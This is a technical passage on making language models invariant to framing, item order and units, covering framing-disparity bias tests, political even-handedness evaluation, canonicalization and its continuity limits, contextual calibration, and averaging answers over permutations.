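Because researchers couldn't agree on which descriptions were equivalent, Kahneman proposed letting the people making the choice decide. Under this proposal, they have made no error if they see both versions and still think the difference justifies different choices. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who saw their conflicting answers wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. Later studies found less support for consistency. In two 1993 experiments by Deborah Frisch, only 69% and 47% of the people who had shown the framing effect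 said that the two versions of the disease problem should get the same answer. When McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", 45% gave different ratings, and only 15% of participants changed a rating after seeing the descriptions side by side. So people's own judgment does not clearly favor treating both versions the same.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

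A speaker has to use some description, just as a list has to have some order. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that no presentation of a choice is neutral. A cafeteria, for example, must put some food where customers see it first, and this affects what they buy. They argue that whoever designs the presentation may as well pick the one that leaves people better off, provided people remain free to choose something else. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) likewise regard framing as an unavoidable part of communication.

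Critics such as the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch answer that influencing people unavoidably is different from steering them on purpose. If the cafeteria's manager arranged the food at random, the arrangement would still affect what people bought, but nobody would be steering them towards a particular dish.

Developers can also often reduce the influence. In Mandel's experiment, the framing effect disappeared once the text accounted for all 600 people, and Bermúdez cites other work in which showing both frames together reduced the effect. Such a description isn't strictly neutral, because it still has to mention either the survivors or the deaths first. But order is easier to deal with than framing, because swapping two clauses is an exact change whose effect a developer can easily test. Thaler and Sunstein are right that a neutral form rarely exists, but some forms distort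 the choice less than others.

### Framing effects in models

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied framing in tests of social bias. They define a model's *framing disparity* as

$$\text{FD} = \text{Bias}(P^+) - \text{Bias}(P^-)$$

where $P^+$ is a set of prompts with favorable wording, $P^-$ is the matching set with unfavorable wording, and "Bias" is whatever score the test already uses. They ran three tests on eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

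The first, BBQ, consists of short scenarios about people from two social groups, each with a question about which of them fits some description. Lim and colleagues used only the questions where the scenario doesn't contain the answer, so "Unknown" is always correct. Some of these questions are about something harmful and others are about something neutral or good. Positive scores mean the model's answers follow a stereotype, negative scores mean they go against it, and zero means no bias.

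For the second test, they took 52 DoNotAnswer benchmark prompts that invite stereotyped replies and had a language model write an opposite version of each. Adding paraphrases brought the total to 520 prompts. The score is the percentage of replies that another model graded as harmful. The table gives results for five of the eight models, and its BBQ scores are for questions about disability.

| Model | BBQ, favorable wording | BBQ, unfavorable wording | Harmful replies, favorable wording | Harmful replies, unfavorable wording |
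|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | −13.3 | 28.1 | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 13.1 | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 29.5 | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.6 | 4.9 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.1 | 43.7 | 1.3% | 0.4% |

On BBQ, unfavorable wording brought out about twice as much bias on average as favorable wording, but on the second test favorable wording brought out more. Lim and colleagues explain that models have more trouble recognizing a stereotype when it is phrased as a compliment. A developer who tested only one kind of wording would therefore underestimate bias on one of the two tests. Larger models generally had smaller disparities, though not always, and the results provide little evidence about the most capable current models.

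The third test has 18,900 questions that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, half of them reversed so that "no" is the favorable answer. With the original wording, Gemma 3 12B gave non-binary people about 24% higher odds of a favorable decision than men, and with the reversed wording, about 22% lower odds. An average over both wordings would show almost no bias, even though the model favored a different group under each.

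Some of these pairs are not strictly equivalent. The paper's opening example pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", and neither statement follows from the other. This matters less on BBQ, where "Unknown" is the right answer to each question, so any other answer is an error even if the two questions differ in meaning. The yes-or-no decisions have no answer key, so the comparison there depends on the reversal being exact.

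Lim and colleagues also propose a remedy. The model answers the question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, uses both versions to write itself a short guideline for a fair answer, and revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model for each question. On BBQ, the method cut the average bias score by 93% and the framing disparity by 92%. Other prompting methods, such as telling the model to treat all groups equally, also reduced bias but often left the gap between framings in place on the other two tests.

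The opposite framing accounts for only part of this. Just asking LLaMA 3.1 8B to revise its answer reduced its bias score on disability from 7.0 to 1.5. Adding the guideline brought it to 0.5, and adding the opposite framing brought it to 0.2. Over the same steps, the size of the framing disparity went from 12.3 to 2.1, then 3.4, then 0.2, so the opposite framing helped there, but it made almost no difference on questions about race.

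A smaller gap can also be misleading. With the full method, the same model's rate of harmful replies fell from 6.3% to about 2.6% for favorable wording and from 3.2% to about 0.9% for unfavorable wording. The gap narrowed from 3.1 points to 1.7, but the rate for favorable wording rose from twice the rate for unfavorable wording to nearly three times. A model could also score perfectly on this part of BBQ by answering "Unknown" to every question, since that is always the correct answer there.

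### Requests from opposing political sides

Political requests raise a related problem. If one person asks a model to argue for one party's health policy and another asks it to argue for the rival party's, the replies should differ, but a fair model should help both people equally well. In the terms used earlier, the content of the reply should be equivariant, changing sides when the request does, and the quality of the help should be invariant.

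Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades both replies on three criteria. The first, *even-handedness*, is whether the replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other two are whether each reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused the request. Counting refusals separately is useful because a model that refused both sides would also be treating them alike.

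Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. The top four scores are too close for their ranking to mean much. The conditions also differed, since the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard instructions, which include being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without any standard instructions.

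Because one of the models under test was also the grader, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement doesn't rule out a bias that the graders share.

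Deciding what equal treatment requires is harder. If a user asks a model to write the best essay for each side, the two essays should be equally good. But if the user asks what research supports each side, and most of it supports one side, an accurate model will give that side a stronger reply. The test would count this as a lack of even-handedness. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of political bias, and the test covers mainly American politics and single replies.

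### A test for framing differences

Two questions can help a developer decide whether a model should ignore a difference in framing:

- Does each description follow from the other by logic or arithmetic alone?
- Would the writer have used the same wording if the facts that bear on the answer had been different?

If two descriptions are equivalent and the choice between them doesn't depend on the facts, the model should ignore the difference. If neither description follows from the other, the prompts are different questions, and the developer has no general reason to expect the same answer. If the descriptions are equivalent but the wording depends on the facts, the wording is evidence, and the model may use it, but only to fill in facts it doesn't already have.

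In an easy case, a bank's software asks a model either "Should we approve this loan?" or "Should we reject this loan?" It uses the same question for every customer, so the wording carries no information about any particular one. If approval and rejection are the only options, the model should reach the same decision either way, answering "yes" to one question exactly when it answers "no" to the other. If the bank could also ask for more documents, a cautious model could reasonably answer "no" to both.

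A harder case is a patient who writes, "My doctor says 15% of patients die within five years of this treatment. Should I have it?" Another patient reports that 85% survive at least five years. The numbers are equivalent, but the doctors may have chosen their words for a reason. Mentioning deaths could mean the treatment is riskier than the alternatives, or that the doctor has doubts about it for this patient. It could also mean nothing, if the doctor always talks this way or the patient reworded the figure out of fear.

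Instead of guessing, the model can ask both patients how the treatment compares with the alternatives and what the doctor recommended. Once it has those answers, the wording adds little information, and two patients in the same position should get the same recommendation. The model can still be gentler with the patient who wrote about dying.

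## Converting every input to one standard form: units and orderings

The simplest way to make a model ignore a feature is to convert every input to the same form before it reaches the model. Software might sort a list of options alphabetically or change every length to meters. Researchers call this *canonicalization*. Translating every prompt into English applies the same idea to language.

A canonicalization is a function $c$ that meets two conditions, which Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, state in general terms. It must turn each input $x$ into a member of that input's own orbit, and it must turn every form of the input into the same member, so that $c(g \cdot x) = c(x)$ for every change of form $g$. If a model $f$ reads only the standard form, then

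$$f(c(g \cdot x)) = f(c(x))$$

and its answer can't depend on the form in which the input arrived. This is true of any model, trained or untrained, and it takes only one run per input.

### What a standard form leaves in place

Converting inputs to a standard form guarantees only invariance. Suppose a company asks a model to compare bids from two suppliers, Acme and Zenith, and its software always lists them alphabetically. If the model favors whichever bid comes first, it will favor Acme every time. The flip rate is zero because the model never receives the other order, but the position bias is as strong as before and now favors names early in the alphabet.

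In BayesJudge's equations, the position bias $\beta$ cancels only when both orders are combined, and sorting the inputs keeps only one order. GPT-4o-mini's bias on news summaries amounted to odds of about 3 to 1 for the second position. With those odds, sorting suppliers alphabetically would favor the one whose name comes later in every close comparison, whereas an arbitrary order would at least favor each supplier some of the time.

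Sorting can also hide position bias from a tester. In the earlier example of four questions, always putting P first would raise orbit invariance from 50% to 100% and worst-form accuracy from 25% to 50% without changing the model. To measure the bias, a tester has to bypass the sorting step and give the model both orders.

### Removing the unit

Units suit this method much better than orderings do, because converting them is exact and choosing meters over feet doesn't favor one competitor over another. A developer can often remove the unit altogether by using ratios. A table 150 cm long is twice as long as a doorway 75 cm wide, and the ratio is still 2 if both are measured in inches. Such a ratio is *dimensionless*, meaning that it has no unit, so it is a true neutral form, which orderings don't have.

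An example from Villar and colleagues shows how much this can simplify a problem. Suppose a model has to predict the time $T$ that an object of mass $m$ takes to fall from a height $h$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The height is in meters, the acceleration in meters per second squared and the mass in kilograms. The mass can't affect the answer, because no other quantity contains kilograms to cancel it. Dividing $h$ by $g$ cancels the meters and leaves seconds squared, so the only formula that gives a time is

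$$T = \alpha\sqrt{h/g}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number without a unit. Instead of learning how time depends on three quantities, the model only has to learn the value of $T\sqrt{g/h}$, which is the same for every fall. Physics gives it as $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. For a fall of 20 meters, with $g$ at 9.8 meters per second squared, the formula gives 2.02 seconds. In feet, $h$ is 65.6 and $g$ is 32.15, and the answer is again 2.02 seconds.

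This reasoning only works if the list of quantities is complete. When air resistance matters, the object's size and the density of the air also affect the time, and the formula above is wrong. Villar and colleagues showed this using simulated data on the light that hot objects give off. They gave a model the wavelength, the temperature and two physical constants, and let it combine them only in ways that made the units match. It couldn't fit the data, because the true formula also contains Planck's constant. When they let the model add one extra constant, with whatever units fitted best, it predicted the data better than an ordinary network with no restrictions on units. So a poor fit can be a sign that a quantity is missing.

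Converting currencies is less exact than converting physical units, since exchange rates change from day to day. A developer who converts prices to dollars has to choose a date, and two reasonable choices can give different amounts.

### How models handle units and number formats on their own

Converting units would be unnecessary if models handled them reliably. Atta-Duncan tested whether five open systems do, including one Qwen model stored at two levels of numerical precision. The test used 3,600 arithmetic word problems, each with a standard version, and rewriting their quantities in other ways brought the total to 8,600 prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column gives the share of problems that a system answered correctly in every form.

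| System | Standard version | Converted units | Fractions | Scientific notation | Every form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lower precision | 99.5 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, higher precision | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 99.6 | 84.8 |

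In the problems with converted units, the quantities appeared in a smaller unit, but the question still asked for the answer in the original one. Four systems had little trouble, but Mistral Small 4 scored 69.9%, compared with 98.0% on the standard versions of the same 1,000 problems. Of its 301 errors, 265 were wrong by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, and the question asks for the total length in meters. The model correctly worked out 3,630 centimeters and then answered "3630 meters".

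Nearly all of these errors came from two of the four types of problem, so they are weak evidence of how Mistral handles units in general. But software can prevent this type of error. If a program had first converted 330 centimeters to 3.3 meters, the model would have received the version it nearly always solved. Fractions caused smaller losses but affected more systems. Mistral and the three Qwen systems each lost 6 to 9 points.

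Scientific notation at first seemed to cause a far larger drop, with scores between 0.5% and 34.7%. Most of the drop came from a fault in the test. The prompt asked for a "number" without specifying a format, and the program that read the answers accepted 1.494e4 but rejected the equivalent 1.494 × 10^4. Once Atta-Duncan converted the answers to the accepted notation, the scores rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Most of the remaining errors for the two 9B systems were replies that had reached the length limit. A tester who standardizes the questions also needs to standardize the answers, or differences in notation will look like errors in reasoning.

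Even a model that gets such questions right may not be converting the units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven small and medium-sized open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. The researchers then examined how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, leaned toward each answer on close comparisons of metric lengths. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76% of the variation. The true difference between the lengths explained 2%, though it could hardly have explained much, because all of these differences were small. The lengths on a common scale explained about 4%. The researchers also altered the model's internal activations. Its answers shifted more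 when they changed the parts that tracked the number and the unit separately than when they changed the parts that tracked the converted lengths.

In a comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m, the numbers and the units are conflicting cues, since 110 is larger than 1.2 but a centimeter is smaller than a meter. Converting both lengths to centimeters reduces the problem to comparing 110 with 120, so the unit no longer matters.

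A question can also specify the unit of the answer. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) asked seven open models, all since superseded, for facts such as a country's economic output per person. The first questions left the unit open to see which one each model would use. For economic output, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17%. They gave food prices per kilogram or per pound, following the country's custom, and distances between American cities in miles 73% of the time.

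The researchers then asked for the same facts in specified units. They scored each answer by how close it came to the true value, with 100 for a perfect match. The usual unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. On food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. Asking in the language that goes with the unit didn't solve the problem. The same model scored 38 points lower in Korean won than in dollars even when the question was in Korean.

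Asking the models to explain their reasoning first helped the largest ones. For economic output, their scores in other currencies had been 72% lower than in dollars, but the gap disappeared with reasoning. In 91% of currency questions, the models began their reasoning from the dollar figure and converted it. The longer replies cost about four times as much, so people who use less common currencies would pay more for the same information. Even with reasoning, the smaller models scored 44% lower in other currencies than in dollars.

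For recalled facts, then, a developer should probably ask for the figure in the unit that sources normally use and convert it afterwards with a program. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated conversion tools work better than relying on the model. The best standard unit therefore varies with the question. Always asking in metric units would be a poor choice for American food prices, which the models recalled per pound.

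### Why no standard order is smooth

Sorting a list of single numbers is as easy as converting a unit. If the temperatures 20.1 and 20.2 change slightly, the sorted list changes only slightly, even if one overtakes the other, because they are equal at the moment they trade places. This makes sorting *continuous*, meaning that small enough changes to the input produce only small changes to the output.

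Items with two or more properties behave differently. Suppose software sorts apartments by a location score out of ten, from lowest to highest, before a model compares them.

| | Apartment P | Apartment Q | Standard order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Location 7.0, size 9 | Location 7.1, size 2 | P, Q |
| After | Location 7.2, size 9 | Location 7.1, size 2 | Q, P |

The two inputs differ only in P's location score, by 0.2 points, but the apartment listed first now has a size score of 2 instead of 9. If the model has a strong position bias, this small change could reverse its recommendation. Using size to break ties wouldn't help, because the location scores aren't tied in either input.

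Dym and colleagues prove that every sorting rule for two or more points in two or more dimensions has such jumps. For example, if two points on a sheet of paper are written as a list, a sorting rule can either keep the order of the list or swap it. Suppose it keeps the order at the start. The points then slide half a turn around each other, without touching, until each is where the other began. The list now contains the same two positions in the opposite order, so the rule must swap them to reach the same standard form. At some moment along the way, the rule must have changed from keeping the order to swapping it, and because the points were apart at that moment, the standard form jumped.

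The argument fails for single numbers because two points on a line can't trade places without meeting. Dym and colleagues use the same reasoning for longer lists. There are only finitely many ways to reorder a list, so a rule without jumps can't switch from one reordering to another while the points move without touching. Points that aren't confined to a line can move this way from any arrangement to any other, so the rule would have to apply the same reordering everywhere. It would then fail to bring different orderings of the same list to one standard form.

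They also rule out a natural compromise, which is to pick several orders for each input and average the model's answers with equal weight. This avoids jumps only if the average includes every order, and ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders.

The theorem concerns points with numerical coordinates, and text changes one character at a time, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a list of written options, but the same fault still occurs. In an alphabetical list of painkillers, paracetamol comes after ibuprofen and naproxen. If the writer uses its American name, acetaminophen, the drug moves from last place to first, although the choice of drugs is the same.

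### Weighted frames

The remedy that Dym and colleagues propose is to average over a few orders with unequal weights, which they call a *weighted frame*. The software sorts the points along several directions and runs the model on each resulting order. The weight of direction $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where $d_i$ is the smallest gap between any two points along that direction. As two points approach a tie, the gap shrinks to zero and so does the weight. By the time the order switches, it no longer affects the average.

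In the apartment example, the two directions could be location and size. The gap in location is 0.1 and the gap in size is 7, so the order by location gets a weight of 0.1/7.1, or 1.4%, and the order by size gets the other 98.6%. As P overtakes Q on location, the weight of the order by location falls to zero and then returns to 1.4%. The order by size stays the same throughout, so the combined answer changes smoothly if the model's own answers do.

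If no two points coincide, $(n-1)d$ directions are enough for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. Ten points on a plane therefore need at most 18 orders. Lists that may contain identical points need more, but still far fewer than all possible orders.

To test the method, Dym and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into lists of 100 points in random order and trained a small network to recognize the digits. The network got 25.5% right with no attempt at invariance and 85.6% when software sorted the points from left to right. Two versions of the weighted frame reached 88.4% and 88.7%, about three points better than sorting, but this required running the network 25 times per test image, each time on a randomly drawn order. With five orders they only matched sorting, and with one they scored about 75%.

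### Whether the jumps matter

A jump in the standard form need not cause a jump in the answer, as *Regularity in Canonicalized Models* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2025) points out in response to the theorem. Suppose the standard form of an angle is a number from 0 up to 360 degrees. Angles of 359.9 and 0.1 degrees point in almost the same direction but have very different standard forms. The answer still doesn't jump if the model gives the same answer at 360 degrees as at 0. The paper proves that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for the whole model to be continuous: the model must give equal answers to any two forms between which the standard form can jump.

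For sorted points, the condition requires the model to give the same answer to every arrangement of points that tie on the first coordinate. The number of such requirements grows exponentially with the number of points, which Tahmasebi and Jegelka call prohibitive. A model that met the condition would also already ignore order among tied points, which is much of what the sorting was supposed to achieve. The reply therefore corrects the theory without making sorting much safer in practice. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) studies the same question for a standard form that a network learns during training, and gives conditions under which the result is continuous.

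Some inputs have no single suitable standard form. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) uses a set of forms for each of these inputs. Even where a standard form exists, finding it can be computationally hard, as it is for a network of linked points whose numbering is arbitrary.

### Better and worse standard orders

Although every standard order of points has jumps, some orders cause fewer problems than others. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, compare them by their *covering number*, which is how many examples it takes for every possible input to lie close to at least one of them. A smaller number should make it easier for a model to learn from limited data. They prove that

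$$N_{\text{orbits}} \leq N_{\text{standard}} \leq N_{\text{all}}$$

where $N_{\text{all}}$ counts every form as a separate input, $N_{\text{standard}}$ counts only standard forms, and $N_{\text{orbits}}$ treats two inputs as close if any of their forms are close. A good standard form comes near the lower limit and a poor one may be no better than doing nothing. Sorting single numbers reaches the lower limit exactly.

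Sorting points by their first coordinate works badly because the covering number grows exponentially with the number of points. A better method is to list the points in the order in which a Hilbert curve reaches them. This curve is a line that winds through the whole space so that points close together on the line are also close together in space. With this ordering, the covering number grows much more slowly, as a power of the number of points.

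Sverdlov and colleagues tested both orders with a simple network that identifies three-dimensional objects from lists of points. The choice of order affected accuracy. On the ModelNet40 dataset, the network correctly identified 44.1% of objects without sorting, 69.2% with sorting by the first coordinate and 74.2% with the Hilbert curve. The last figure is close to the 75.5% achieved by DeepSets, a network built to ignore order.

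The choice matters less for short lists. The largest of the three covering numbers is at most the smallest multiplied by the number of possible orders, which is two when comparing two answers. The error limits that Sverdlov and colleagues derive from these numbers may also be loose. Based on these limits, averaging over every order should do at least as well as sorting, but the limits apply only to the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Canonicalization*, find that either method can do better, depending in part on the amount of training data.

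### Blank inputs as a stand-in for a neutral form

Since sorting leaves the bias in place, a developer might try to measure the bias and correct for it. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a method for this, called *contextual calibration*, for prompts that contain a few solved examples followed by a new case. The developer replaces the new case with a blank such as "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each possible answer. The blank contains no evidence, so any preference should come from the rest of the prompt. The developer then divides the model's probabilities on real cases by its probabilities on the blank and rescales the results to add up to one.

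Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Given a blank input, it assigns "positive" a probability of 70% and "negative" 30%. Given a real review, it assigns 60% and 40%. Dividing each probability for the real review by the matching one for the blank gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 39% and 61%. The corrected answer is "negative", because the review lowered the probability of "positive" from its level with no review.

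The blank removes the question's content but keeps the feature that a neutral form of the question would remove. The solved examples still come in some order, the instructions still have some wording, and the whole prompt is still in some language. *Calibrate Before Use* acknowledges that the model's answer to the blank changes with the choice, order and format of the examples. The developer therefore estimates the bias in only one form of the prompt and has to repeat the measurement for any other.

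Such an estimate can still be useful. If a judge compares two identical blanks, it has no reason to prefer either, so in BayesJudge's equations $\theta$ is zero and the log-odds of picking the first are $2\beta$. Subtracting this from the log-odds for a real pair would leave $2\theta$, the judge's preference without the position bias. But the correction is only right if the bias is the same for blanks as for real answers, and several studies give reasons to doubt that blanks are a good guide:

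- *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the overall results of GPT-J, an early open model. This suggests that "N/A" itself favors certain answers.
- *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model leaned toward saying that it does, possibly because the two texts matched.
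- *LAMPO* (2024) points out that some answers really do suit a blank. When the task is to detect hate speech, "N/A" is correctly not hateful, so treating the model's preference for that answer as a bias would make the correction worse.

Random words from the same subject area work better than "N/A" in some of these cases. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, using more of them gradually reduced GPT-J's tendency to label tweets as hateful. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *RBCorr* (2026) still compares a newer correction with contextual calibration and other existing methods.

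## Averaging the answers over every form

Sorting a list shows the model only one order and doesn't remove its bias in that order. A developer can instead run the model on every order and combine its outputs. Suppose a model judging two answers, P and Q, gives P a 95% chance of being better when P comes first and 30% when P comes second. The average is 62.5%, whichever order the answers arrived in.

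Developers can read such percentages directly from many open models. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) label each option with a letter, look up the probability the model assigns to each letter as its next word, and rescale these probabilities to add up to one.

### The group average

Let $f$ be a model whose output is a number or a list of probabilities, and let $G$ be a finite group of changes of form with $|G|$ members. The *group average* of $f$ is

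$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(g \cdot x)$$

*Symmetrization* means turning a function that isn't invariant into one that is. The most common method is the group average, which Dym and colleagues also refer to by its older mathematical name, the Reynolds operator.

To see that the average is invariant, suppose the input arrives in another form, $h \cdot x$. The terms of the sum are now $f(g \cdot h \cdot x)$. As $g$ runs through the group, the combined change $gh$ also runs through every member exactly once, because if two choices of $g$ gave the same $gh$, undoing $h$ would show that they were the same choice. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, so $\bar{f}(h \cdot x) = \bar{f}(x)$.

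If $f$ is already invariant, every term equals $f(x)$, and so does the average. Averaging therefore doesn't change a model that already ignores order.

The probabilities have to refer to the items, not their positions. In the example, the judge replies "first" with 95% probability when P comes first and 70% when Q comes first, where "first" means Q. Averaging these gives 82.5% for "first", which doesn't help in choosing between P and Q. The developer has to undo the swap before averaging, so that 70% for "first" becomes 30% for P. The same goes for framing. Before averaging the replies to the bank's "approve" and "reject" questions, a developer must swap "yes" and "no" in the replies to one of the questions.

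The average over positions is useful for measuring the bias. *BayesBench* (2026) compares it with the $1/K$ that each of $K$ positions would get from an unbiased model. In the example, the first position gets 82.5% instead of 50%, an excess of 32.5 points. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes another sign of bias, which is that the probabilities for the answer shown first don't add up to one over the two orders. Here they add up to 1.65.

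### Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and majority vote

The 62.5% is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which gives $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.30} = 0.534$ for P and $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.70} = 0.187$ for Q. Normalizing these to add up to one gives 74% and 26%. A majority vote counts only the winner in each order, so P and Q get one vote each and tie.

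With two answers, a vote ties exactly when the judge flips, so it decides only the pairs on which the judge gave the same answer both times. For the least consistent judge that Zarei and colleagues studied, it would leave more than half of the pairs undecided. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports such pairs separately, as comparisons the judge can't resolve, because an average would hide them. A judge that gives P 62.5% in both orders has the same mean as the judge in the example but is far more consistent. A developer who uses a mean can preserve this difference by also recording the variance over the forms.

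The two means correspond to different assumptions about position bias. The geometric mean removes the bias exactly if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as it does in BayesJudge's equations. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of P's probability to Q's, so the odds after combining are the geometric mean of the two original odds, and the log-odds are the ordinary mean of those for the two orders:

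$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2\theta + 2\beta) + (2\theta - 2\beta)\right] = 2\theta$$

The position bias $\beta$ cancels, however large it is, leaving only the judge's preference $\theta$. In the example, the log-odds of 2.94 and −0.85 have a mean of 1.05, which corresponds to 74%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove the same for longer lists. They assume that an option's score is the sum of one number for the option and one for its position, and that every option occupies every position equally often. Averaging the logarithms then gives every option the same total for position, which rescaling removes.

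*BayesBench* proves that the arithmetic mean is exact if position adds a fixed amount to the probability. Under that assumption, the judge's real preference for P is 62.5%, and position moves it up or down by 32.5 points. But a fixed shift of that size can't apply to every pair, because a real preference of 90% would become 122.5% in one order. A fixed shift in log-odds doesn't have this problem. *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in statistical models of paired comparisons back to 1977.

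If position acts on the log-odds, the arithmetic mean lies too close to 50% whenever the judge has both a preference and a position bias. Statistical models that omit position have a similar problem. In a simulation from *OSCAR* (2026), such a model's estimate of how strongly a judge responds to quality fell from 1 to 0.08 as the position effect grew from 0 to 4. When the model included position, the estimate stayed at 1.

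But the log-odds assumption is only approximate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had eleven open models choose among 20 options in two tasks and averaged the logarithms over 20 orders, so that every option occupied every position once. Reversing the list still changed the averaged answer on 14% of inputs in one task and 18% in the other, compared with 33% in both without averaging. Reversal would have made no difference if position effects simply added up, so some of the effect of order must come from something else, such as which options are next to each other.

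The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means hardly affects which answer wins, and with two answers and two orders it never does. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of P in the two orders, the arithmetic mean favors P when $p_1 + p_2 > 1$. The geometric mean favors P when $p_1 p_2 > (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$, and expanding the right-hand side reduces this to the same condition.

With more options, the arithmetic and geometric means can disagree, but Khan, L and Misri (2026) found in *Bits or permutations?* that both means and a vote were almost equally accurate. They gave two small Qwen3 models 1,200 questions with four options each and combined the answers from four orders. Because this left out 20 of the 24 possible orders, the combined answers still depended somewhat on order. They depended on it least with the geometric mean in all eight settings where the model still performed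 above chance. For the smaller model, stored at low numerical precision, using a different set of four orders changed 27% of answers with the geometric mean, 31% with the arithmetic mean and 33% with a vote.

The arithmetic mean is safer when the developer can't see the model's probabilities and has to estimate them by running each order several times and counting the answers. If a judge by chance never picks P in ten runs of one order, the estimate for that order is zero, and so is the geometric mean, however strongly the other order favors P.

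### The effect on squared error

Averaging does more than make the answer invariant, because it also brings the probabilities closer to the truth on average. Let $y$ be 1 if P is better and 0 if Q is, let $p_g$ be the probability of P on form $g$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the arithmetic mean over all forms. The error on one form splits into two parts:

$$p_g - y = (p_g - \bar{p}) + (\bar{p} - y)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the forms produces a cross term, $2(\bar{p} - y)$ times the average of $p_g - \bar{p}$. That average is zero, which leaves

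$$\mathbb{E}_g (p_g - y)^2 = (\bar{p} - y)^2 + \mathbb{E}_g (p_g - \bar{p})^2$$

The average squared error of the single forms therefore equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance over the forms. If P is better in the example, the squared errors in the two orders are 0.0025 and 0.49, which average 0.246. The squared error of the mean is 0.141 and the variance is 0.106, which add up to 0.246 before rounding. The variance over the orbit defined earlier counts the probabilities of both answers, so it is twice as large.

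Krogh and Vedelsby proved this identity in the 1990s for teams of separate models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to explain why a team of AI forecasters beats its average member. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) applies it to a single model that reads a list in different orders.

The variance doesn't depend on $y$, so averaging reduces the squared error by 0.106 whether P or Q is better, and a developer can measure the benefit without an answer key. The benefit is largest for the judges most affected by order and zero for a judge that ignores it.

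This guarantee covers only the arithmetic mean, as the table shows for the same judge.

| Method | Probability of P | Squared error if P is better | Squared error if Q is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order at random | 0.95 or 0.30 | 0.246 | 0.496 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.625 | 0.141 | 0.391 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.067 | 0.548 |

The geometric mean gives a more confident prediction, which helps if P is better. If Q is better, it does worse than picking an order at random. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, show that each measure of error has a matching way to combine predictions. The arithmetic mean matches squared error, and the geometric mean matches logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. In the example, the geometric mean lowers the average logarithmic loss by 0.33 whichever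 answer is better, from 0.63 to 0.30 if it is P and from 1.68 to 1.35 if it is Q.

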